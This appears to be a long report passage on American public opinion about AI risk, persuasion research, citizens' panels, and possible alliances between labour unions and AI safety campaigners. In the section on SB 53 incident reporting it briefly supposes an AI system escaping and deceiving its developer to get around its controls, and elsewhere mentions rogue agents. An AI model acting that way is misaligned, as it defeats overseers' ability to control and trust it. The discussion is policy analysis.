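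Americans were already suspicious of the companies' motives. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. When Navigator Research asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 21% chose AI companies. It is harder to suspect an employee of advertising when they give up a job to warn people, as Jacob Coxon did.

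Campaigners who tell people to listen to experts invite the reply that AI experts are generally more optimistic than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by Pew Research Center in April 2025, compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 AI experts surveyed in 2024. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, against 11% of the public, and 39% expected job losses, against 64% of the public. The question about daily life wasn't about extinction, though, and more than half of both groups feared that government regulation wouldn't go far enough.

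Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to have reassured the public much. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while over roughly the same period the share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. Navigator Research did find that 26% of frequent AI users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of those who used AI rarely or never, but the frequent users were probably more hopeful to begin with.

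### Believing it and caring more about something else

The strongest obstacle in these data is salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote, act or name their priorities. About 17% of adults told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which would be about 45 million people in a country of roughly 270 million adults. PauseAI's best week brought in 681 volunteers. Even allowing for how few people volunteer for anything, most of the 45 million must either not quite mean it or not see what they could do. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said.

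How important people seem to consider AI also depends on the poll question. On election day in November 2026, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI. Navigator Research lets people choose five priorities for the president and Congress, and in October 21% included AI. AI was level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

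The number is much larger when the question is less demanding. In exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor. Voters can say this about several issues, and the question itself brings data centres to mind. Still, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped decide key races, and that well-funded pro-industry political committees struggled to turn their spending into victories.

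Unlike the risk of extinction, data centres are visible and noisy, they may raise people's electricity bills, and a local council can refuse permission for one. Public opposition to them may help people who worry about catastrophe, because a politician who has won votes by opposing data centres has less to fear from the industry. But residents who want a data centre built elsewhere may not care whether the models it runs are tested.

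Job loss would affect most people more directly, but even there people often fear it for others rather than themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. This increase gives unions a growing number of members with a personal reason to care.

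### Did the 2026 incidents change opinion?

The events most likely to have moved opinion were the Hugging Face hack in July and, in September, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. Finding out whether they did requires comparing answers to the same question from before and after each event.

The share of people who think AI endangers humanity seems hardly to have changed. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same as in August 2025. The October poll surveyed 4,506 adults, including the registered voters, according to World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險*, so it would probably have picked up a shift of more than three or four points. On another Reuters/Ipsos question, 39% said in September that AI was harming society, compared with 36% in August, but a three-point difference between polls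 of about 1,300 people could easily be chance.

The importance Americans gave AI rose much more. AI was among the top five priorities of 7% of Americans in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Navigator Research says no other issue it tested grew as much that year. Most of the increase came after August, when the hack was already public, so the resignation, Amodei's essay and the election campaign may have contributed more than the hack. The polls can't separate these effects or show what the 21% had in mind, though some were surely thinking of electricity bills.

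The share of voters who said the government shouldn't use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* covers the earlier poll, which surveyed 4,446 adults.

The events of 2026 seem to have made people who were already worried take the issue more seriously, but to have convinced few others. Campaigners might therefore gain more by giving worried people something to do than by trying to frighten those who aren't worried.

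### Experiments on what to say

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the AI ethics critics' complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

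The polls fit this result. Talk of extinction became far more common between 2024 and 2026, yet the share of Americans expecting job losses rose from 64% to 71%. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of people saw a high risk of large job losses, twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence against the claim that individual readers can worry about only one thing at a time. It doesn't test the more plausible version of the objection, which is that journalists, legislators and funders, who have limited space, time and money, neglect present harms when they turn to extinction.

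The best evidence on which messages and speakers are most persuasive comes from election campaigns. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The average effect on how people intended to vote was less than one percentage point, and it varied little with the content or the sponsor. Messages about AI may do better, since most people had firm opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and fewer have them about superintelligence.

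If the differences between messages are that small, most tests will miss them. Suppose one video persuades 50% of viewers and another 51%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 39,000 people in each group. Detecting even a five-point difference would take nearly 1,600 in each. A campaign group that tries ten slogans on 200 people each will mostly be choosing between them by chance.

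A survey experiment also provides little evidence of lasting belief. Participants read what the researcher gives them, hear no counterarguments, and answer a few minutes later. Outside the experiment, they might have scrolled past the text, and they may forget it within a week. Saying that the government should act is also much easier than writing to a legislator.

Holding a longer conversation with people may matter more than choosing the right words. In a field experiment on prejudice against transgender people, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had canvassers talk with voters in Miami for about ten minutes each. The study followed 501 voters, and the drop in prejudice was still there three months later. The same approach may not work for AI, because the canvassers asked people to recall their own experience of being judged, and nobody has experience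 of a superintelligent machine. An AI safety group could test this with the same design by talking to a random half of the people on a list, interviewing everyone again after three months and recording who has contacted a representative.

### Videos and books

Video makers try to hold people's attention for longer than an advertisement can. In July 2025, the 80,000 Hours channel AI in Context released a film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies lose control of their systems. The film drew millions of views. Two months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a bestseller.

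Neither had a visible effect on answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind's future, but polls are too imprecise to detect the effect of a single book. If 300,000 American adults read a book and a third of them changed their minds, that would be 100,000 people, or about 0.04% of adults. A book aimed at the public has a better chance of influencing politics if some of its readers are journalists, legislators or future campaigners.

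Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare video makers in *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025). They start with the minutes people spend watching, adjust them for quality and divide by cost:

quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost.

The audience weight is higher for viewers who are more likely to matter, such as people in the industry or government. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys its message, and alignment measures how closely that message matches what the evaluators think viewers should hear.

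Suppose two hypothetical channels each cost $100,000. A popular one gets a million views of six minutes each, or 60 minutes of viewing per dollar. A specialist podcast gets 20,000 listens of an hour each, or 12 minutes of listening per dollar.

| | Minutes per dollar | Audience | Fidelity | Alignment | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular channel | 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
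| Podcast | 12 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43 |
| Podcast, lower audience weight | 12 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 13 |

The podcast comes out nearly three times better than the popular channel, or slightly worse, depending on a guess about how many ordinary viewers one podcast listener should count for. The two are equal at about 1.7 viewers per listener.

The right audience weight depends on what the video is for. If a donor wants to recruit researchers, one promising doctoral student may be worth a thousand casual viewers. If the aim is to win elections, the weight should be close to 1 for everyone, because each voter has one vote. A single ranking therefore can't serve both purposes. The alignment weight has a similar problem because it is higher for videos that agree with the evaluator, so a funder who is wrong about AI would give high ratings to videos that share the mistake.

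Minutes are also a doubtful unit. The first ten minutes someone hears about the subject probably change more than the tenth hour, so counting minutes overrates a channel that keeps the same fans for years. Some viewers searched for the topic because they already agreed. Others may remember a video's pictures better than its argument, which would leave them worried without understanding the subject any better. Abramovitch and Chen's method at least makes donors state their assumptions, but donors would learn more from a cheap survey of viewers before and after watching, with a comparison group, than from better weights.

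### Citizens' panels

Citizens' panels address misunderstanding by giving a few people time to study an issue. Organisers draw members of the public by lot, let them question experts who disagree, and ask them to agree on recommendations. In the 1970s, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a panel of lay people consider research on altered DNA.

Panels on AI have varied in size and purpose. In November 2023 the British group Connected by Data brought together 11 people for its People's Panel on AI, which followed the public events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Belgium convened 60 citizens in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, to advise on AI policy. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave.

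A small panel can cross-examine witnesses and write a report that a minister might read, but its votes are a poor estimate of national opinion because a random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The Meta forum was large enough to measure how people's views changed as they learned more, though people with strong opinions about chatbots were probably more eager to take part. Meta also had a stake in the subject, and whoever picks the experts and the questions can influence the result.

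Panels are too small to work well as outreach, since a video can reach more people in a minute than Belgium's panel did in months. They are more useful as evidence of what people would think if the argument were clear to them. If a panel heard the case for catastrophic risk alongside its strongest critics and most members left unconvinced, the problem would be the argument or its evidence, and better videos wouldn't fix it. If most left convinced, politicians would have a reason to take the 62% more seriously. A panel that hears independent experts in public may also get around some of the suspicion of AI companies, since nearly half of Navigator Research's respondents would trust such experts to regulate AI.

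### The risk of polarisation

Some people in AI safety would rather avoid mass outreach. They fear that once the public takes sides, one party will adopt AI safety and the other will oppose it, making quiet progress with officials from both impossible. A law that only one party supports may also last only until the next election.

Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal since 2023. That year, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). By June 2026, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats. The gap between the parties has narrowed, but liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans have moved apart, as concern rose from 45% to 63% among the former and fell by 14 points among the latter.

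The ideological gap in concern about human extinction from AI has clearly grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If years of warnings had provoked a conservative backlash, that second figure should have fallen by more than one point. Republicans did become less worried about AI in daily life, as one would expect if they were following a president who promotes the industry.

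This supports the usual reply to the worry: party leaders will take positions on AI whether or not campaigners speak to the public. If campaigners keep quiet, voters will hear about AI mainly from politicians and companies. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right have both called for federal action, so a campaign can find messengers each side already likes.

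What a campaign demands probably affects polarisation more than how much outreach it does. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation, but only 69% and 43% supported limits on building data centres. A safety campaign that also backs those limits therefore loses majority support among Republicans. International action divides Democrats and Republicans further, and PauseAI's central demand is an international halt. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

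## Labour unions and AI safety

Unions already have much of what campaigners like PauseAI are trying to build. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has 65 member unions with nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). It also has local offices, paid lobbyists and long experience getting members to vote. Some people in AI safety hope that job losses will lead unions to use these resources to oppose the race to build more powerful systems.

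### What a union can do

A union's basic power is to bargain. In the United States, once most workers in a unit choose a union, the employer must negotiate with it over pay, hours and working conditions. Management can make most other decisions alone. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, only over the effects on its workers. So a union at an AI company could probably force talks about dismissals and workloads, but not about whether to train a more powerful model.

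Unions can also strike, lobby and mobilise their members. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, that local labour councils would steer members towards their state legislatures because little was happening at the federal level. She also said unions would make AI an issue in the midterm and presidential elections.

If one in a hundred of the American Federation of Teachers' 1.875 million members wrote to a legislator, they would send 18,750 letters, nearly twice the number of emails that ControlAI's British subscribers have sent. Those emails won very few signatures, but a union can also offer a legislator an endorsement and people to knock on doors.

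A union's first obligation is to its members. American law requires it to represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly, and its officers have to win elections. A clause against automated dismissal helps the people who pay dues, whereas preventing a catastrophe helps everyone, including people who never joined. A union leader who spent a year on catastrophic risk while members lost shifts to software would have trouble justifying that to them.

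Unions' statements reflect these priorities. SEIU (2023), which represents over two million service workers, began a letter to the Senate with electronic monitoring and automated management. Shuler calls AI "a right now issue". Her federation's agenda would limit surveillance, prevent discrimination by algorithms and give workers a say in how employers use AI.

In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7% said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. Only about half of the workers said their employer used AI at all, and some of those employers may not use it for monitoring, so the gap between 94% and 7% may be only partly the failure to disclose that Shuler describes.

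### What unions have won on AI

The best-known union contracts on AI came out of the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days. Under its contract, studios can't treat AI output as literary or source material, which protects writers' credits and pay. A studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. It can't require them to use AI, but they may use it if the studio agrees. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to challenge such training.

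The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days. Under the resulting contract, studios must get an actor's informed consent before making a digital replica, and must give a reasonably specific description of how they will use it. When a replica made during a production stands in for the actor, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked. Studios must also notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one. Neither contract limits what AI companies may build.

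A 2024 draft bill from Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) would have made employers assess the risks and consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them. Workers would also have had a right to an explanation and to human review. The government didn't adopt the bill.

Transport unions have asked for self-driving vehicles to have a person on board. In 2023 and 2024, the Teamsters persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that state regulators already had the power to set rules. The requirement would protect drivers' jobs and might prevent crashes, but opponents could portray it as a way to keep jobs that the technology had made unnecessary.

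California's labour federation had more success on the issue of dismissal, although its first bill, SB 7, failed. The bill, described in Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*, would have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before using automated systems for decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Business groups objected that it treated independent contractors like employees. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

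He signed a narrower version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers only discipline and dismissal. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), an employer who relies "primarily" on an automated system must have a human corroborate the decision, using either the information behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate it, the employer can't use the system's output. The employer must also give the worker written notice, and the worker can ask for a description of the personal data used.

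The word "primarily" may weaken the law, because an employer can claim that the software was only one factor among several. The law also excludes gig workers, who are among the people most likely to be managed by software. But the duty to corroborate requires more than having a manager approve the software's decision. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) names the state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as the law's enforcers.

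Newsom signed two related laws with it. One bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions. The other requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices when automation is the cause, which jobs are being cut and what technology is replacing them. The federation's February proposal also included a longer warning period for such layoffs, 90 days according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), but the final law does not seem to extend the period.

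### Union support for AI safety bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic harms and guard against them. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the student group Encode. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The sponsors' statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists five labour organisations among the bill's supporters.

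SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, dropped most requirements except transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and Newsom signed it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters. Three are labour organisations, and the others include Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) drew a different group of labour organisations. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, helped to coordinate it.

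| Labour organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Federation of Labor Unions | yes | yes | – |
| SEIU | yes | California branch | – |
| Iron Workers | yes | California council | – |
| SAG-AFTRA | yes | – | yes |
| UFCW (food and retail workers) | yes | – | – |
| American Federation of Teachers | – | – | yes |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | – | – | yes |

A dash means only that an organisation isn't on the published list. No labour organisation is on all three.

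SAG-AFTRA's reasons for supporting SB 1047 are the best documented. The union took no part while the bill was going through the legislature, then wrote to Newsom in September 2024 asking him to sign it. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reports that the letter mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons but based its argument on harms members had already suffered from fake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. The bill wasn't designed to stop either. The Verge thinks the union saw strategic value in joining the coalition.

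That month, Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA supported. According to the union, one restricts contracts that let a studio use a digital replica in place of the actor's own work, and the other requires an estate's consent before anyone uses a dead performer's voice or likeness. Both addressed its members' most important needs more directly than the safety campaigners' bill, which did not become law.

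The sponsors' statement doesn't explain why the other unions supported SB 1047. SB 53 gave unions at least one specific benefit, 3 of the 14 seats on the body planning a public computing cluster (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

It is hard to find AI safety groups supporting unions' bills in return. ITPro and TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) both quote the president of California's labour federation on SB 947, and neither mentions an AI safety group. A safety group may have sent a letter that went unreported. But if safety groups want unions to support bills about catastrophe, visibly helping with bills about dismissal would be an obvious way to earn that support.

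### From partnership to a call for a pause

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has moved closest to the AI safety position. In summer 2025 it accepted Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners in a five-year, $23 million academy to train teachers in AI. By May 2026 the union was taking a much harder line, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). Its president, Randi Weingarten, wanted to ban AI tutors in elementary schools and companion chatbots for children under 16.

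The AFT also signed the declaration, which the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026. Hardin (2026) says the signatories wrote it over several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. It has 34 principles, including a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, arguing that superintelligence could, by definition, replace every job.

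The declaration shows that the two sides can agree on a text, but it commits unions to very little. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute. The AFL-CIO's technology institute signed, but the federation itself isn't on the list.

Weingarten went further after the Hugging Face hack. In September she spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, and her column *AI safety must be the priority* (2026) appeared five days later. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction".

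On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until independently verified safeguards exist. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Her demands are very close to PauseAI's, and she leads a union with nearly two million members.

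This is still one leader's statement, published in the first person in her own newsletter. The test will be whether the AFT spends money on it, raises it with the legislators it endorses, or persuades other unions to follow. But the change took less than a year and a half, and it began with subjects teachers already knew about, such as children's use of screens.

Little else is documented. In April 2026, union leaders joined Senator Bernie Sanders at an event where he renewed his call for a pause on AI development. Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* describes that pause as lasting until there is support for displaced workers, rather than until the systems are proven safe. There is little public evidence of AI safety groups unsuccessfully approaching unions, but neither side has much reason to publicise a refusal.

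### Organising inside AI laboratories

Staff at AI companies might be the most useful people to unionise, since they could refuse to build something dangerous. So far they have mostly acted through open letters. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) describes a letter supporting SB 1047. Its signatories included Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI. Staff can sign a letter without a union, but it doesn't give them a contract or protect them if they refuse a task.

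The clearest attempt to form a union was at Google DeepMind, where about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. They objected to Google's decision to drop its promise not to use AI for weapons, and to its dealings with Israel's military. They were concerned about how customers would use the technology, not about losing control of it. No union appears to have a contract that covers safety decisions at a leading AI company.

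People in AI safety have also doubted whether such a union would help, because many employees seem less worried about the dangers than their managers are. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back. He was reinstated within days, although the employees had no union and did not strike. The board had a legal duty to put the company's mission before profit, and many of the employees were expecting to sell valuable shares. Staff at a laboratory can evidently have great power when they act together, but they may use it to protect the company's growth.

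A narrower union might still help by defending members punished for reporting a danger and by giving frightened employees someone to turn to besides their manager. Contract workers who test or rate models may need this most, since companies can replace them more easily and few of them own shares.

### What keeps unions and AI safety groups apart

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the movement issued its warnings before building a coalition broad enough to turn people's anger into political action. Unions would fit naturally in such a coalition, but they and safety advocates disagree about which harms are urgent. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, complain that AI safety concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk while neglecting AI's effects on work. Safety advocates can reply that a system able to escape human control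 could also do most people's jobs, so slowing its development would serve both causes.

That reply works only while the shared goal is to slow a reckless AI race. Many people in AI safety would welcome a safe system that did nearly all the work, provided people shared the benefits. A union could oppose even that system, because it would lose most of its members and, with them, the power to demand a share.

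Unions may also settle for less than AI safety advocates want. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*, many workers see practical advantages in AI and mainly object when employers impose it on them. A contract that guaranteed consultation and a share of the savings could satisfy them without reducing catastrophic risk. Some people in AI safety therefore fear alliances whose members seem to agree only because they use the same words.

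AI safety's main funder got most of his wealth from Facebook, and union leaders now campaign against technology billionaires. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that these leaders call the heads of the industry "oligarchs". Unions that take the industry's money are also criticised. When the AFT agreed a safety standard with Microsoft, World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacked the union for dealing with a company that pays for the union's academy. That site is hostile to most union leaders, but Arria's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) also found objections among ordinary members.

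The AFT's experience suggests that a funder's money doesn't always buy agreement. Weingarten said the companies kept their promise not to influence what teachers learn, though they were slow to adopt the academy's safety and privacy standards. She became more critical of the industry after taking its money. A foundation that wanted unions' trust could pay for union-controlled research on AI in the workplace, which the unions would publish themselves, without asking them to address extinction in return.

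Few people belong to both the labour and AI safety movements. McAleese counts about 1,100 people in AI safety, far fewer than the AFL-CIO has members, and unions are rare at technology companies. Universities are an exception. The United Auto Workers represents doctoral researchers across the University of California, including at Berkeley, so some people studying AI safety there already belong to the same union as car workers. A member who goes to meetings and helps with pay disputes could raise AI safety with much more credibility than a visitor from a campaign group.

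**Language.** On 15 September 2026, the day Weingarten spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, the AFT warned of an "existential threat" from AI. In *AFT Demands Financial Regulators Investigate AI Bubble Risks to Workers' Retirement Security* (2026), the phrase refers to the harm to members' pensions if AI companies' debt-laden expansion collapsed. The Verge likewise describes actors as seeing an existential threat to their livelihoods. For unions, "safety" usually means not getting hurt at work. Shuler introduced her warnings about AI by citing the 5,070 people killed on the job in 2024.

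This confusion is easier to fix than the conflict of interest, because campaigners can describe the event they fear instead of using its label. "An AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and staff can't stop it" means the same thing to a nurse and a researcher.

**Data centres.** Arnet (2026) notes in *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?* that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers opposes moratoriums on building data centres. Electricians can earn good money building them, even if the models run there later replace office workers in another union. The AFL-CIO debated the subject at its convention and decided to support data centres built with union labour, community consent and care for water and electricity. Shuler told Mueller she wouldn't support a moratorium, although Sanders, her ally at the April event, had proposed one.

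The Iron Workers are the best evidence that this division need not prevent unions from supporting AI safety laws. Their members build large structures, yet the union supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, which set rules for companies that train models without restricting construction. The union would find a long pause on frontier AI harder to accept, because companies that couldn't train larger models would need fewer new buildings.

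### Demands both sides could make

Whistleblower protection serves the aims of both unions and AI safety advocates. Unions exist partly to protect workers who complain, and outsiders often can't learn about dangerous models unless an employee tells them. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill to meet objections. An engineer in another department could notice the same danger and have only the older, general protections. A campaign to extend the law to all staff and contractors would be a sensible first joint project.

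Incident reporting also has broad appeal. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition mostly covers incidents that have already hurt someone or done enormous damage. If an AI system escapes and harms nobody, the developer must report it only if the system deceived the company to get around its controls and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

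Unions have useful experience reviewing near misses. At many American airlines, pilots can report their own mistakes, in most cases without punishment, and a committee of the airline, the union and the regulator reviews the reports. The union's seat on the committee helps persuade pilots that the protection from punishment is real. A similar committee could review near misses with AI, and it would give unions a role that companies and regulators can't fill.

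Human authority over decisions is the most popular demand but the least precise. SB 947 concerns managers dismissing workers, whereas AI safety researchers want people to be able to stop a powerful system that resists. A law can achieve the first aim without advancing the second. The two overlap in places such as hospitals, power stations and railways, where a mistake could kill many people. Unions and safety groups could demand that a qualified person there has the time, information and power to overrule the machine. The vetoes of the Teamsters' truck bills suggest that campaigners would need evidence that this person prevents accidents, or opponents would say that the rule only preserves a job.

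### What the BlueGreen Alliance had to offer

Environmentalists had the same problem with unions, because limits on pollution can put people out of work. In the early 1990s Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the American oil and chemical workers' union, proposed a fund that would give these workers an income and pay their tuition for several years. His idea of pairing environmental limits with support for the people who lose their jobs became known as a "just transition".

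The United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006, after years of working together, including on trade campaigns. The alliance gave both sides a permanent staff and a place to negotiate before taking public positions. It concentrated on policies that served both, such as support for factories making wind turbine parts. It also supported the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which gave many clean energy projects five times the basic tax credit if they paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices, so the same subsidy produced more clean power for environmentalists and better jobs for unions.

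The alliance split over the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried Canadian oil to the United States and employed members of the Laborers' International Union. Although the alliance itself took no position, some of its members publicly supported President Obama's rejection of the pipeline, even though it meant lost work for the Laborers. The Laborers left in January 2012, and their president called the environmental groups "job killers".

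A moratorium on data centres could easily divide AI safety advocates from construction unions, as the Keystone XL pipeline divided environmentalists from them. A coalition that includes those unions would do better to avoid a moratorium and start with whistleblower protections and incident reporting. If it later wanted a pause that stopped construction, it would have to offer the builders something first. Paying 50,000 of them $100,000 each for a year, for example, would cost $5 billion, which only a government or the AI companies could afford. Some American union leaders have called "just transition", the promise of support for workers displaced by a policy, an invitation to a fancy funeral, and workers have reason to doubt such promises.

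California came closer to a convincing offer at Diablo Canyon, its last nuclear power station. In 2016 the owner agreed with a union of electrical workers and several environmental groups to close the plant by 2025, with about $350 million to keep staff until then and retrain them. Regulators approved only part of the money, and the legislature had to pass a law restoring the rest. In 2022, worried about electricity shortages, the state decided to keep the plant open.

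AI safety groups have an advantage that the environmentalists lacked. Closing a coal mine eliminates the miners' jobs at once, while the benefit is spread over everyone. Slowing the development of AI that could replace teachers, actors and clerks would protect their jobs for a while, and most of the immediate losses would fall on construction workers and people at technology companies. A coalition would therefore have to compensate a fairly small group, but that group includes members of some of the best-organised unions in the country.

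## What other new fields did in their early years

Other new fields have had to recruit people, find money and deal with scepticism from neighbouring fields. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) examine groups that pursue a research programme despite resistance from their own discipline. They propose that such a movement is more likely to appear when high-status people are unhappy with the discipline's main ideas. They also propose that it is more likely to succeed if it can get jobs, grants and equipment, if its members have places to spend time with possible recruits, and if they present their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the discipline.

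Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, introduces these propositions as a starting point that still needs a comprehensive test. Frickel tells him that case studies alone can't produce general knowledge, and says he would like direct comparisons between disciplines and countries. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that the theory lists helpful conditions but explains little about how they work. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because once a movement has succeeded, a historian can nearly always find an eminent supporter and conclude that the message suited the audience. The theory is useful only if failed movements lacked these advantages.

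Luke Muehlhauser later studied the early growth of several fields for Coefficient Giving (*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, 2017). He looked for fields that resembled AI risk research as it was in 2016, because the foundation expected to apply the lessons to that field. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and student clubs, and that these often worked. He read quickly, and considers most of his accounts more likely to be wrong than his longer account of bioethics.

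### The phage course

Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist who had turned to biology, met the microbiologist Salvador Luria at the end of 1940. Luria later said they were "probably the only two people interested in phage" (bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria) as a way into molecular biology. They wanted to know how one virus particle could enter a bacterium and about 200 come out half an hour later, according to a memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Explaining that would also show something about how genes copy themselves.

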